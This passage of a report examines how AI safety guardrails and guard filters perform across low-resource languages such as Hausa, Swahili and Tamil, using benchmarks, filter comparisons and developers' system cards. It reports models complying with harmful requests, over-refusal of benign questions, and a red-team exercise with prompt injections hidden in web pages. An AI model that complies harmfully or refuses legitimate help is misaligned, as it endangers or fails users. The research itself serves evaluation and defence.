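Each layer of a language model turns the text it has read into a long list of numbers. Oppong and colleagues averaged these lists for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference, which they call r(English), is the direction in which a harmful request shifts the model's internal state, and earlier research had linked this direction to refusal. They repeated the subtraction in each African language and calculated how much of the English shift survived. For Hausa:

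Retained share = [r(English) · r(Hausa)] ÷ [r(English) · r(English)] × 100

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If harmful Hausa prompts shifted the model exactly as English ones did, the share would be 100 per cent. Zero means no shift in the English direction, and a negative share means a shift the opposite way.

For literal Hausa translations, the share was between −1.6 and 1.0 per cent in models from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba. Every other combination of language and model stayed below 10 per cent except Swahili in Meta's Llama, at about 27 per cent.

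The team also rewrote each prompt to suit local culture, which changed the results very little. Plain translation already removes nearly all of the signal, leaving little for local wording to remove, so the problem in these models starts as a language gap. The result is weaker evidence about context gaps, because most of the prompts began as an English list of harms that left out most dangers that only a local person would think of.

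It is less clear how well the internal measure predicts behaviour. Oppong and colleagues also calculated the chance that a model would produce a standard refusal such as "I'm sorry", and it averaged about 1 per cent. The chance was highest in Hausa, at 3.6 per cent, even though Hausa had the weakest internal signal of the four languages. This calculation does not capture refusals in other words or answers that are nonsense. The most direct evidence comes from native speakers who read the answers. They found a case in which Mistral's model complied with a harmful request in fluent, correct Swahili, so poor comprehension cannot explain that failure.

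### Separating the causes of a failure

A model might give an unsafe answer in Swahili because it is unsafe in every language, because it is weak in Swahili, because the request is hard to recognise in any language, or because that one request comes out strangely in Swahili. A plain failure rate mixes all of these together. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separate them with item response theory, a method from educational testing. From a table of right and wrong answers, it estimates how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. Here the pupils are AI models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a safe answer is a right one:

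P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

- θ is the model's general ability to answer safely.
- δ is the model's extra strength or weakness in this language.
- β is how hard the prompt is in English.
- γ is how much harder the language makes prompts in general.
- τ is how much harder this particular prompt is in this particular language, after allowing for everything else.
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.
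- σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1, using σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Suppose a model has an ability of 2, and a prompt has a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. In English the other terms are zero by definition, so the chance of a safe answer is σ(2), or 88 per cent. If the model is slightly weaker in Swahili (δ = −0.2) and Swahili prompts are slightly harder (γ = 0.3), the chance falls to σ(1.5), or 82 per cent. If this prompt also has a τ of 3, the chance falls to σ(−1.5), or 18 per cent. The remedy for the first drop is better Swahili training in general, but the second requires someone to look at that prompt.

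The formula alone does not separate a hard language from one in which every prompt happens to be hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore pick 40 prompts whose difficulty seems similar in all ten languages and hold τ close to zero for those. For the other 275, they assume that most values of τ are near zero and allow a large one only when the data strongly support it.

The researchers tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four randomness settings. Each of the 61 resulting configurations answered every prompt ten times in every language, for a total of 1.9 million answers.

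English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all of those from xAI (which makes Grok) and DeepSeek. Configurations of the same model are not independent, but the proportion is similar when each model is counted once (6 of 16). Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0 per cent of English prompts and 12.3 per cent of Bengali ones. A check with another AI model found few cases where Grok had failed to understand the Bengali, and correcting for them changed the rates by less than a percentage point. OpenAI's models followed the expected pattern more closely and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

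Models were, however, less consistent in low-resource languages, refusing a prompt on one attempt and answering it on the next. These languages also had more prompts with a large τ, with 44 per cent in Javanese and 34 per cent in Swahili, compared with 17 to 27 per cent in the other seven languages.

Bad translation explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ, though it had a large effect on the extreme cases. Seven of the 15 largest gaps came from one question about stealing a car, in seven languages. The Bengali version asked how to heat a car, so the models were answering a more innocent question. Theft has the largest average gap of any harm category among the extreme cases, partly because of this question. Native speakers also examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and saw a cultural mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to American social security numbers.

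The judge in this study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, agreed with one human grader on 93 per cent of 300 answers and with another on 97 per cent. This is much higher than the agreement for the judge in Singapore's exercise in Japanese, perhaps because GPT-5.2 is newer. However, the human graders relied on Google Translate for most languages. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, which were three of the four languages with the lowest agreement. With only 30 answers per language, this may be chance, but it may also mean that machine translation hides subtler failures. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with a Claude model as the judge, the measured failure rate of one small OpenAI model rose from 6.6 to 9.7 per cent.

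### Why languages do not form a simple slope

The results for Grok suggest that safeguards do not weaken steadily in every model as a language's supply of text shrinks, so a developer cannot always rely on starting with the languages that have the least text. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found more exceptions with 45,000 test items in 12 languages. Its vulnerability score combines a test of whether a model recognises harmful text with how often the model gives unsafe answers, and a lower score is safer. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.95 in English, 6.97 in Arabic and 5.93 in Thai.

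Claude was also over-cautious in Arabic and Thai. Ning and colleagues suggest that it had seen too few borderline examples in those languages to learn which requests to refuse. A low vulnerability score can therefore hide over-refusal. Claude scored worst in Hungarian (28.27), although Hungarian has more text online than Bengali (24.00) or Malay (26.56). A small model from Alibaba was more vulnerable in English than in nine of the other 11 languages.

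Some of this variation may come from the test itself. Ning and colleagues combined translated prompts, text that native speakers had written online, and prompts rewritten to have the same force in another language and culture (transcreation). This makes the prompts more realistic, but part of the Thai test has no exact English counterpart. Machine translation alone would have left many errors. In a sample of 500 prompts per language, an AI model's first translations contained errors in 71 per cent of Bengali prompts and 36 per cent of Malay prompts. Repeated correction and human editing cut these rates to 12 and 3 per cent.

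Safety can also vary within a single country. In *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 prompts in formal Indonesian, with matching versions in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. They found that models built for Indonesia often gave unsafe answers, particularly in colloquial Indonesian and the local languages. Most people do not write to chatbots in formal language, so a test in formal Indonesian could make a service look safer than it is. The Farsi part of Singapore's exercise had the same limitation, because its translators used formal Farsi.

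Azmi and colleagues also added harms that an English list would leave out, such as misrepresenting traditional rituals or presenting supernatural claims as proven science. One of their categories is advocacy of regional separatism, which they expect a model to refuse. Many Indonesians would agree, but some people in Papua would call such advocacy political speech.

Results also vary across South Asian languages. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten models prompts on caste, religion, gender, health and politics in 12 of these languages, and found only 12.8 per cent agreement across them. A deployer could therefore infer little about a model's safety in Tamil from a pass in Hindi.

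Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can alter the pattern again. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports experiments in which researchers fine-tuned three families of open-weight models on such data in nine languages. In some combinations of training and test language, the models became four times as likely to comply with harmful requests. If the charity in Kano fine-tuned an open-weight model on ordinary Hausa health advice, it would need to repeat its safety tests afterwards in both English and Hausa.

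### From test scores to real harm

These studies are good evidence that safeguards work unevenly across languages and are often weaker where text is scarce. They do not show how many people get hurt, because that also depends on how often real users make harmful requests, which nobody knows. Suppose a Hausa service handles a million messages, and the model fails on 10 per cent of harmful requests in English and 60 per cent in Hausa, roughly as Faruna found. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, the service gives 60 unsafe answers, compared with 10 at the English failure rate. If one in 100 is harmful, it gives 6,000, compared with 1,000.

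Most of the test prompts are also written as if by a user who wants to do harm or is asking for something improper. A model could score perfectly on them and still give the rat-poison answer, which followed an innocent question.

The scores don't show who is responsible, but they are relevant to what developers can change. Companies' models differ widely in how they handle the same language, and developers' training choices are a likely reason. This weakens the claim that poor results in Swahili are unavoidable when there is little Swahili text, but it doesn't show how much it would cost to improve them.

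The results also go out of date quickly. Singapore's exercise used models from 2024, and the Japanese team dates its part to before February 2025. The newest models that Zhang and colleagues tested were mostly fast, cheap versions from late 2025. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may be safer in Hausa or only more fluent. A deployer choosing a model today has to run its own tests or rely on whatever results the developer publishes for each language.

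## Experiments in building safety filters for more languages

A deployer that cannot retrain a model can still add a separate guard model to filter harmful content. If a guard model trained on a dozen well-resourced languages also worked in Hausa, one well-funded laboratory could protect most of the world's users. Otherwise, somebody has to collect examples in Hausa. Four research teams have tried different ways of building multilingual filters. Their results suggest that a central team can cover harms that are similar everywhere, but not harms that only local people know about.

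### CREST: 13 languages standing in for 100

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, built a filter on XLM-R, a small open model that had already read text in 100 languages. Their recipe has five steps:

1. Translate one set of harmful prompts into all 100 languages.
2. Run the translations through XLM-R, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and average the lists for each language.
3. Group the languages whose averages are close together, which gave eight clusters.
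4. Pick one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster, 13 in total, including Hindi, Arabic and Swahili.
5. Translate about 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12 languages and train XLM-R to label them safe or unsafe.

The idea is that XLM-R represents related languages in similar ways, so what it learns about harm in Hindi should carry over to Marathi. The larger version of the filter has 0.56 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of many guard models. Its average F1 score over six tests was 86.3 per cent in English. In 11 languages for which it had no safety examples, its scores ranged from 82.6 per cent (Icelandic) to 86.3 per cent (Javanese), and it scored 83.9 per cent in Hausa.

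Bansal and Mishra also checked whether training in the target language would have helped. A filter trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 per cent in Assamese, and one trained on Assamese scored 84.7. In Sindhi, the Hindi filter did slightly better than the Sindhi one. The Assamese and Sindhi training data and the tests were machine-translated from English, so these results don't show whether it would be worth collecting prompts written by speakers of those languages.

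Results were mixed on prompts that were not translations. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of natively collected prompts, the larger version's score fell to 56.8 per cent, while the smaller version scored 69.4 per cent. The larger version scored 81.8 per cent on a native set in Indian languages. Bansal and Mishra released only the smaller version for download, and it averaged 79.1 per cent in Hausa.

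### Translating more, or adapting before translating

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) used far more data in *PolyGuard*. They took English prompts and answers, had AI models label the harms, and translated the text into 16 other languages, keeping the English labels. This produced 1.47 million of their 1.91 million examples. The rest came from real conversations with chatbots. They then fine-tuned three open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

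The budget allowed people to check only 50 examples per language. The checkers rated the translations at 81 out of 100 on average, and their majority verdict on whether a text was harmful rarely changed between the English and the translation. But individual checkers often disagreed about what was harmful (their agreement was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so some of the labels were doubtful even before translation.

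One PolyGuard model scored 87.1 per cent at spotting harmful requests in its developers' own test, which covers the 17 languages it was trained on, none of them African. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, tested the smallest version on the languages of Singapore. It scored 75.7 per cent in Chinese, which was in its training data, but averaged 43.6 per cent across Malay, Tamil and Singlish, a local creole based on English.

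At the chip company NVIDIA, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, tried to make translated data more local without employing local writers:

1. An AI model sorts English examples into general and culture-specific ones. A question about how to rob a house is general, while a request for a joke about Jews is culture-specific.
2. A second model rewrites the culture-specific examples for each target culture, still in English. In the version for India, the joke is about Sardars, a name for Sikh men.
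3. Google Translate puts everything into eight languages.
4. Software translates each example back into English and discards it if its safety label has changed.

The result was 386,661 examples in nine languages, including English, and a filter with 8 billion parameters. Cultural rewriting raised the average score from 81.7 per cent with plain translation to 82.8. Nearly half of that gain came from the PolyGuard prompts, which Kumar and colleagues had translated from English, so the improvement is weak evidence that the filter handles content from other cultures better.

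Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting model sometimes made only superficial changes or none. Mustafa and Wu give the example of replacing an American social security number with Aadhaar, India's identity number, while the underlying list of harms stays Western. This method could produce a question about *shinkafar bera* only if an English example already concerned a household poison that people mistake for food.

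Joshi and colleagues reported comparable performance in languages outside the training data and found that training on four or more languages helped. But the 11 additional languages they tested were Korean, Hebrew and nine European languages, all of which have much more digital text than Hausa.

### BabelSafe: rules from regional regulations

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided translation. The team collected 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI from 13 countries. GPT-5 read each document in its original language, extracted the prohibitions and sorted them into categories. AI models then wrote requests that broke each rule, along with similar requests that did not. The models also disguised some requests as routine professional enquiries. Five models labelled each example, and the team kept it only if at least four agreed. Human annotators working in their own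 languages agreed with 81.6 per cent of the labels in a sample.

Zhao and colleagues used the 31,000 training examples to build BabelGuard, a filter with versions of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The larger version can read a written rule together with the message it is checking. It scored 90 per cent on the disguised requests, while Qwen3Guard, a filter from Alibaba, scored 8. The comparison favours BabelGuard, which had trained on similar requests and received the relevant rule, while Qwen3Guard had neither advantage. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the rule but not the special training, scored 84 per cent with almost no false alarms.

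Much of BabelGuard's lead over ordinary filters may therefore come from being given the rule. If so, the charity in Kano could improve a filter without training a model. A nurse could write that *shinkafar bera* is a poison and that the filter should flag any answer treating it as food. The filter would still need to process Hausa well enough to apply the rule.

However, AI regulations are a poor guide to most local dangers. Many of the extracted rules concern things like record-keeping and product certification, and five of the 13 language settings share the European Union's AI Act. No document came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. The method also copies whatever a government wants to forbid, and seven of the 17 documents came from China and Saudi Arabia.

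The four filters compare as follows. The scores come from different tests, so they do not rank the filters.

| Filter | Training data | Parameters | Results beyond its training languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST | About 30,000 English examples, translated into 12 more languages | 0.28 or 0.56 billion | 82.6 to 86.3% in 11 languages, on translated tests |
| PolyGuard | 1.91 million examples in 17 languages | 0.5 to 8 billion | 43.6% on average in Singlish, Malay and Tamil, for the smallest version |
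| CultureGuard | 386,661 examples in 9 languages, some set aside for testing | 8 billion | "Comparable" in 11 languages, all with plenty of text |
| BabelGuard | 31,000 examples in 13 language settings | 1.5 or 7 billion | 82% on average for the larger version, on older tests that mix the 13 settings with other languages |

### Thirteen filters in Singapore

Chua and colleagues, who work at Singapore's government technology agency and a local university, built their test, RabakBench, from web forum comments in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, and AI-written prompts designed to fool existing filters. A human reviewer removed the unconvincing prompts. Six Singlish speakers labelled 50 examples, which the team used to choose three AI models to label the rest by majority vote. Language professionals then agreed on 20 reference translations each for Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and an AI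 model used these as a guide to translate all 1,341 examples.

The team ran 13 filters on the finished test. These five show how much the results varied:

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 78.89% | 68.82% | 39.04% | 2.32% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 66.50% | 0.59% | 18.49% | 0.57% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 60.53% | 54.20% | 65.92% | 73.77% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 81.73% | 86.64% | 81.57% | 76.67% |
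| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 79.04% | 82.47% | 84.28% | 83.26% |

WildGuard, an open filter built for English, had an F1 score of 2.32 per cent in Tamil, which means it caught only about 1 per cent of the harmful messages. A company in Singapore that tested it only in Singlish would not have discovered this. Amazon's filter was one of five that the team had tried to fool, which may have lowered its scores but can't explain why it did so much better in Singlish than in Chinese.

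Qwen3Guard is the best evidence for central filters. A large company built it for many languages at once, and it scored about as well in Tamil as in Chinese. However, 76.6 per cent of the test examples were harmful, so a program that flagged every message would have had an F1 score of 86.7, higher than any filter's average. The scores are useful for finding filters that miss nearly everything in a language, but they are a poor measure of false alarms.

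Filters need local knowledge to avoid false alarms in Singlish. People in Singapore say "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is the metro) to express frustration, but most of the filters treated it as a serious sign of self-harm. The Tamil examples began as Singlish, so they leave out harms that arise only among Tamil speakers. *SEA-SafeguardBench* tested filters on 21,640 human-verified examples in eight Southeast Asian languages and found that even the best filters struggled with local cultural situations and harms.

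Foo and Khoo report in *LionGuard* that their locally trained filter in Singapore beat widely used moderation services by at least 14 per cent at separating safe from unsafe Singlish. That comparison came before Qwen3Guard, so it does not show that a local filter would still do better.

### Why the best score went to Bodo

Bodo, a language of northeast India, has far less digital text than English or Bengali. *Annihilate Hates (Task 4, HASOC 2023)* (Ghosh, Senapati and Pal, 2023) describes a competition in which teams trained programs to recognise hate speech in three Indian languages. Nineteen teams entered for Bodo, and their best F1 score was 0.85, compared with 0.77 for Bengali and 0.73 for Assamese. Mustafa and Wu cite a later analysis of these competitions in which the best English score was 0.81.

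In the analysis, label quality partly explains the result. The Bodo comments were the easiest to classify, and agreement between the people labelling them was 0.633, against 0.366 for English, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When people disagree about whether similar comments are hateful, a program learns from contradictory examples, and some of its reasonable answers then count as wrong in the test.

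The Bodo comments were easier to classify, so Bodo speakers do not necessarily have a better filter than English speakers. Still, the result is encouraging, because a small team can write clear instructions and train its annotators much more easily than it can increase the amount of Bodo text on the internet. But somebody local has to do that work first. *Hate speech detection in low-resourced Indian languages* reports that its researchers prepared their own Assamese and Bodo datasets because so little labelled data existed.

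### Translation and native authorship

Translation is cheap and produces matching examples in many languages, which makes comparisons easier, but the translating model can change the content. Mustafa and Wu describe a Chinese and English benchmark, SafetyBench, whose developers found that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe text and altered some unsafe answers. The developers switched to another translation service, but still dropped the category of sensitive topics because the Chinese and English answers to political questions differed too much.

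Native authors can write about things that no English example would contain. Thirty Bengali speakers wrote the 3,000 items in BengaliMoralBench, which cover how to behave during planned power cuts and how *zakat*, an obligatory Muslim payment, differs from voluntary charity. This work costs more. RTP-LX, a test in 28 languages, paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to rewrite prompts for each language. Native authors can also skew a test toward one country, as in the Arabic benchmark AraSafe, where about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt.

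The charity can translate some examples instead of paying native speakers to write them all. A request for bomb-making instructions means much the same in Hausa as in English, so a translation that a Hausa speaker has checked is probably good enough. The money is better spent on having native speakers write examples about local poisons, slang and remedies. If a Hausa-speaking nurse is paid $30 an hour and writes ten usable examples an hour, 1,000 examples cost $3,000, plus the cost of checking them. A funder could afford that, and perhaps a group of charities could too, but it may be too much for one small organisation.

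### False alarms in a small service

Suppose the charity receives 100,000 messages a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 80 per cent of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful messages | 800 | 200 |
| 99,000 harmless messages | 4,950 | 94,050 |

Precision = 800 ÷ (800 + 4,950) = 0.139

Only about 14 per cent of the filter's alarms in the charity's service are correct, and its F1 score there is about 24 per cent. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, 94 per cent of its alarms would be correct and its F1 score would be about 86 per cent. The filter itself is no worse in the service, but harmless messages are so common there that even a small error rate produces thousands of false alarms.

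If a nurse needs one minute to check each alarm, the 5,750 alarms take 96 hours a month, more than half a full-time job. Six out of every seven would be false, so she might start to dismiss them without reading carefully. If the charity blocks flagged messages automatically instead, it turns away 4,950 harmless ones, some of them from women asking about bleeding or miscarriage. For half of the alarms to be right, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.8 per cent of harmless messages.

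The assumed error rates are not unusually high. The smaller BabelGuard caught 57 per cent of the harmful disguised requests in BabelSafe and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The larger version caught 97 per cent but wrongly flagged 19 per cent. Zhao and colleagues wrote those harmless requests to look suspicious, so ordinary health questions should cause fewer false alarms, at least in a language the filter handles well.

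The rate at which filters block harmless questions can be far higher in a less familiar language. Mustafa and Wu cite an experiment with a crude filter that blocks text when its wording is statistically unusual. The filter blocked 87.1 per cent of harmless questions in Bengali and 97.9 per cent of those that mixed languages.

A second, slower check could make the number of alarms manageable. If it kept 90 per cent of the correct alarms and dismissed 90 per cent of the false ones, the nurse would receive 720 correct alarms and 495 false ones. She could review these in about 20 hours, but 80 more harmful messages would get through. To find out whether the second check is worthwhile, the charity would need Hausa speakers to label a sample of its own messages, including plenty of ordinary ones.

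To catch errors like the rat-poison answer, the charity needs a filter that checks the model's answers, which is harder than checking incoming messages. In BabelSafe's test of answers, the larger BabelGuard caught 49 per cent of the harmful ones with almost no false alarms, and PolyGuard caught 24 per cent.

### What a central team can supply

A large developer is well placed to train the underlying model, translate examples of common harms and pay for the computing. CREST's small drop in performance between English and Hausa and Qwen3Guard's results in Tamil suggest that this work carries over to other languages, including some with little available text. It would be wasteful for every regional team to repeat it.

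Native speakers are needed to list local dangers, collect harmless phrases that sound alarming, and label the final test. FanarGuard, for Arabic, and UbuntuGuard, for African languages, are attempts to include local norms in this work from the start. Filters that take written rules as input could make local contributions much quicker, since a nurse can write a rule in minutes, but someone would have to test how well these filters apply rules about Hausa.

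Evidence from live services is scarce. The papers on CREST, PolyGuard, CultureGuard and BabelGuard all evaluate their filters on prepared test sets. Of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, only S-Eval reported validation in a production setting. Thian reports in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs* that Singapore's government runs a local filter, LionGuard 2, on its AI Guardian platform. Even with government backing, the filter only partially supports Tamil, one of the country's four official languages.

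## What frontier developers publish and promise

A charity choosing a model for its Hausa service can start by reading what the developer has published about the model. The most detailed documents are system cards, which Google calls model cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes them as technical reports on how companies develop, evaluate and deploy AI systems. Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, and some make joint commitments.

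A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, but it also has a product to sell and chooses which tests to report. Its admissions of weakness are therefore more convincing than its good scores. A missing score is harder to interpret, because the company may never have run the test, or may have run it and kept the result private.

### Safety results in system cards

Anthropic (2026) publishes summaries of its system cards, including those for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in September and October. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model that OpenAI released in September. The company has also described its open-weight filter in a technical report, OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* dates from February 2026. Each of these documents breaks its results down differently:

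| Document | Example of a published result | How the developer divides the results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summary for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Safe answers to all 300 harmful requests about elections; refusals of 0.33% of 300 legitimate ones | By product and length of conversation |
| Anthropic, summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Even-handed on politics in 97.9% of cases through the service for software developers, 99.0% on Anthropic's website | By product |
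| OpenAI, card for GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 out of 100 on a health test for clinicians' uses, 58.3 on a general health test | By version of the test |
| OpenAI, report on gpt-oss-safeguard | General knowledge on a par with the models it came from | Tested in 14 languages, but not on filtering |
| Google DeepMind, card for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Automated safety scores | As changes from the previous model |

Anthropic's election test is the kind a deployer needs because it counts both the harmful requests a model answers and the harmless ones it refuses. However, the summary does not break down the results by language. A deployer in Kano would have to assume that the results also hold in Hausa, and independent tests give little reason to do so.

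Translation alone would not make the political test suitable for Nigeria. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and Anthropic's example pairs a Democratic view of healthcare policy with a Republican one. Translated into Hausa, that pair would still be about American politics. A Nigerian version would need writers who know which issues divide Nigerians. It would also need Hausa speakers to check the grades, because Anthropic uses another Claude model to grade the responses.

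OpenAI built its main safety benchmark for Astra to resemble difficult conversations from real use. In describing the benchmark, OpenAI does not say which languages those conversations were in. If the conversations reflect real traffic, a language with few users would contribute few examples unless OpenAI added more.

The health scores are closer to the charity's work, but an overall score can hide a serious failure in one language. Suppose 5 per cent of a health test were in Hausa, and a model scored 20 on those questions and 60 on the rest, for an overall score of 58. Raising the Hausa score to 60 would greatly improve the service for mothers in Kano but add only two points to the overall score.

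Google reports how much a model's score changed from the earlier model's, but not the earlier score, so a gain of one point could mean a rise from 98 to 99 or from 50 to 51. For the evaluation approach, the Gemini 3.1 Pro card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card from November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, a card from July 2026, likewise refers them to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index shows that the company published a card for Gemini 4 Argon in October. A deployer comparing several generations may have to open several documents to interpret one number.

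OpenAI's report on its filter covers 14 languages, using professionally translated exam questions. But OpenAI notes that these questions do not directly assess how well the filter classifies content under a written policy. A model can answer a history question correctly in a language and still miss a threat written in that language. Anthropic lists multilingual work among the capabilities it tested in Claude Opus 5, and the same caution applies there.

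### What outsiders can check

Even careful companies publish wrong numbers. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing the card because it had set up the test incorrectly. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within two days, including figures labeled with the wrong model. Both companies followed good practice by recording the changes publicly, but outsiders could have found the health error only by running the test themselves.

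Outside researchers can at least try to check Astra's health scores, because the test is public. A university in Kano could translate part of it into Hausa, have nurses check the translation, and put the questions to the model. The results would not be directly comparable with OpenAI's, but they would show whether the Hausa score was far below the English one. An open-weight filter such as gpt-oss-safeguard is even easier to check. Chua and colleagues ran it on their own test in Singapore's languages.

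Developers also bring in outside testers. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, on 1,810 attempts to redirect Astra with instructions hidden in material such as web pages. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.0 per cent for the previous model. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 that researchers at METR, an AI evaluation organisation, reached findings consistent with part of Anthropic's own risk assessment. A developer could similarly work with a university in Kano to test its models in Hausa.

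Any such test should cover both the model and the product around it. OpenAI ran its main safety tests on Astra without the additional safeguards that customers get, so the results describe only the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that make it suitable for general release.

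Those safeguards could affect a health service. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that a less capable model answers many biology questions that the safeguards flag. If the safeguards wrongly flagged harmless questions more often in Hausa than in English, Hausa speakers would get weaker answers more often, and only Anthropic could correct the flagging. Developers can repair a filter after release. Anthropic has already changed the biology safeguards on an earlier version, Fable 5, and reports that this substantially reduced false alarms. It would help the charity to know how far false alarms fell in Hausa.

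### The industry's own account

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded to work on safety, published a brief on multilingual evaluations for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and serious cyberattacks. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) acknowledges that "safety training rarely occurs in non-English languages" and that, where it does, it covers only a handful of well-resourced ones.

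The admission counts against the Forum's own members, so it is stronger evidence than the same claim from a critic. It also supports the explanation that developers have put little effort into safety training outside English, which they could change. The brief gives no figures for individual companies, so it cannot show which of them does the most training in other languages.

The Forum also leaves open whether safety worsens outside English because of the model, the filters around it, or both. It wants developers to test the model and the filters separately, because problems in each need different fixes. It similarly distinguishes linguistic weaknesses from cultural ones, which correspond roughly to language gaps and context gaps.

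To show what local testers can find, the Forum cites an exercise organised by Singapore's media and technology regulator. More than 350 people in nine Asian countries tried to get models to produce stereotypes in regional languages, and they succeeded more than 1,000 times. The exercise dealt with bias, and the Forum acknowledges that much less work exists on how culture affects the most serious risks.

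No company can test more than 7,000 languages in depth, so the Forum suggests three tiers:

1. Full coverage for a set of high-priority languages, which developers would choose by number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources.
2. Basic coverage for additional languages.
3. A minimum level of safety for low-resource languages, along with some targeted research.

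The brief does not assign languages to tiers, and Hausa could fit in either the first or the third. It has enough speakers to support a case for full coverage, but so little digital text that it might receive only the minimum. A developer that gave most weight to available resources would focus on languages that already have plenty of them.

The Forum wants tests of deliberate attacks to cover more languages than the tiers would, because an attacker can use a language that few customers speak. These extra tests would do little for users with innocent questions, such as a woman who asks about rat poison.

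Some of the Forum's advice would be just as useful for everyday harms. It recommends that developers report results separately by language, dialect or script, type of harm and method of attack, instead of combining them into one score. It also recommends that they report how often graders disagreed and validate any model used as a judge separately in each language. If the Forum's members followed this advice for health questions, the charity could look up the failure rate in Hausa and see how far to trust it.

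Tests for the most serious risks cannot be published in full, because the questions may contain dangerous details. Each translator or translation service that handles them adds a risk of leaks, and export laws may restrict who can read them. The Forum therefore recommends keeping the questions private while publishing the methods and overall results. This is reasonable for questions about weapons, but the same concerns don't justify a developer withholding its questions about household poisons.

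The graders must also be both fluent in the language and expert in the danger, and few people are. This is partly why the Forum calls government safety institutes "natural partners". They have public funding and roots in their own countries, so they can bring together local specialists and provide secure computers. Singapore's joint exercise shows that institutes can do such work. But taxpayers then bear some of the cost of checking a commercial product, and the arrangement gives little help to a language whose speakers live in countries without a capable institute, where a developer may wait indefinitely for a partner.

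The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 address the same shortage. According to the Forum's summary, they recognise the need to strengthen multilingual capabilities and to develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultures. These are separate goals. A developer could make its model much more fluent in Hausa without improving its safeguards, and the model's mistakes might then be more convincing. Progress on evaluation is easier to verify if a company names the languages, explains who wrote the questions and publishes dated scores.

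### What OpenAI lets a country change

OpenAI has published rules for adapting its models to individual countries. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains that few countries can build a frontier model and that governments have asked for sovereign AI they can build with OpenAI. Its first example is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that includes the local curriculum and teaching methods.

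Some limits, which OpenAI calls red lines, apply to every version, and a government cannot negotiate their removal. OpenAI will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as mass violence, persecution and mass surveillance. It also prohibits using them to manipulate people on a large scale or to weaken participation in civic life.

OpenAI also promises that in products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, localization may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or the balance of facts. For example, a version for one country could address users more formally, but it could not describe a strike only from the employers' side.

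If a law requires ChatGPT to leave information out of an answer, OpenAI promises to tell the user in that answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It also promises to identify anything a law requires ChatGPT to add.

A notice works less well against a slanted answer, because nothing may be visibly missing. The answer can include every major fact and still give the government's explanation four paragraphs and its critics' one sentence. To detect the slant, someone has to ask the local and global versions the same question, compare the answers, and know the dispute well enough to judge what a balanced answer would include.

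The substance of a model's answer can also change unintentionally between languages, as the Farsi answer about girls' schooling did in Singapore's exercise. A rule about deliberate localization would not cover such changes. To find them, OpenAI would have to compare its models' answers across languages regularly, including in countries that have never asked for their own version.

### The version for the United Arab Emirates

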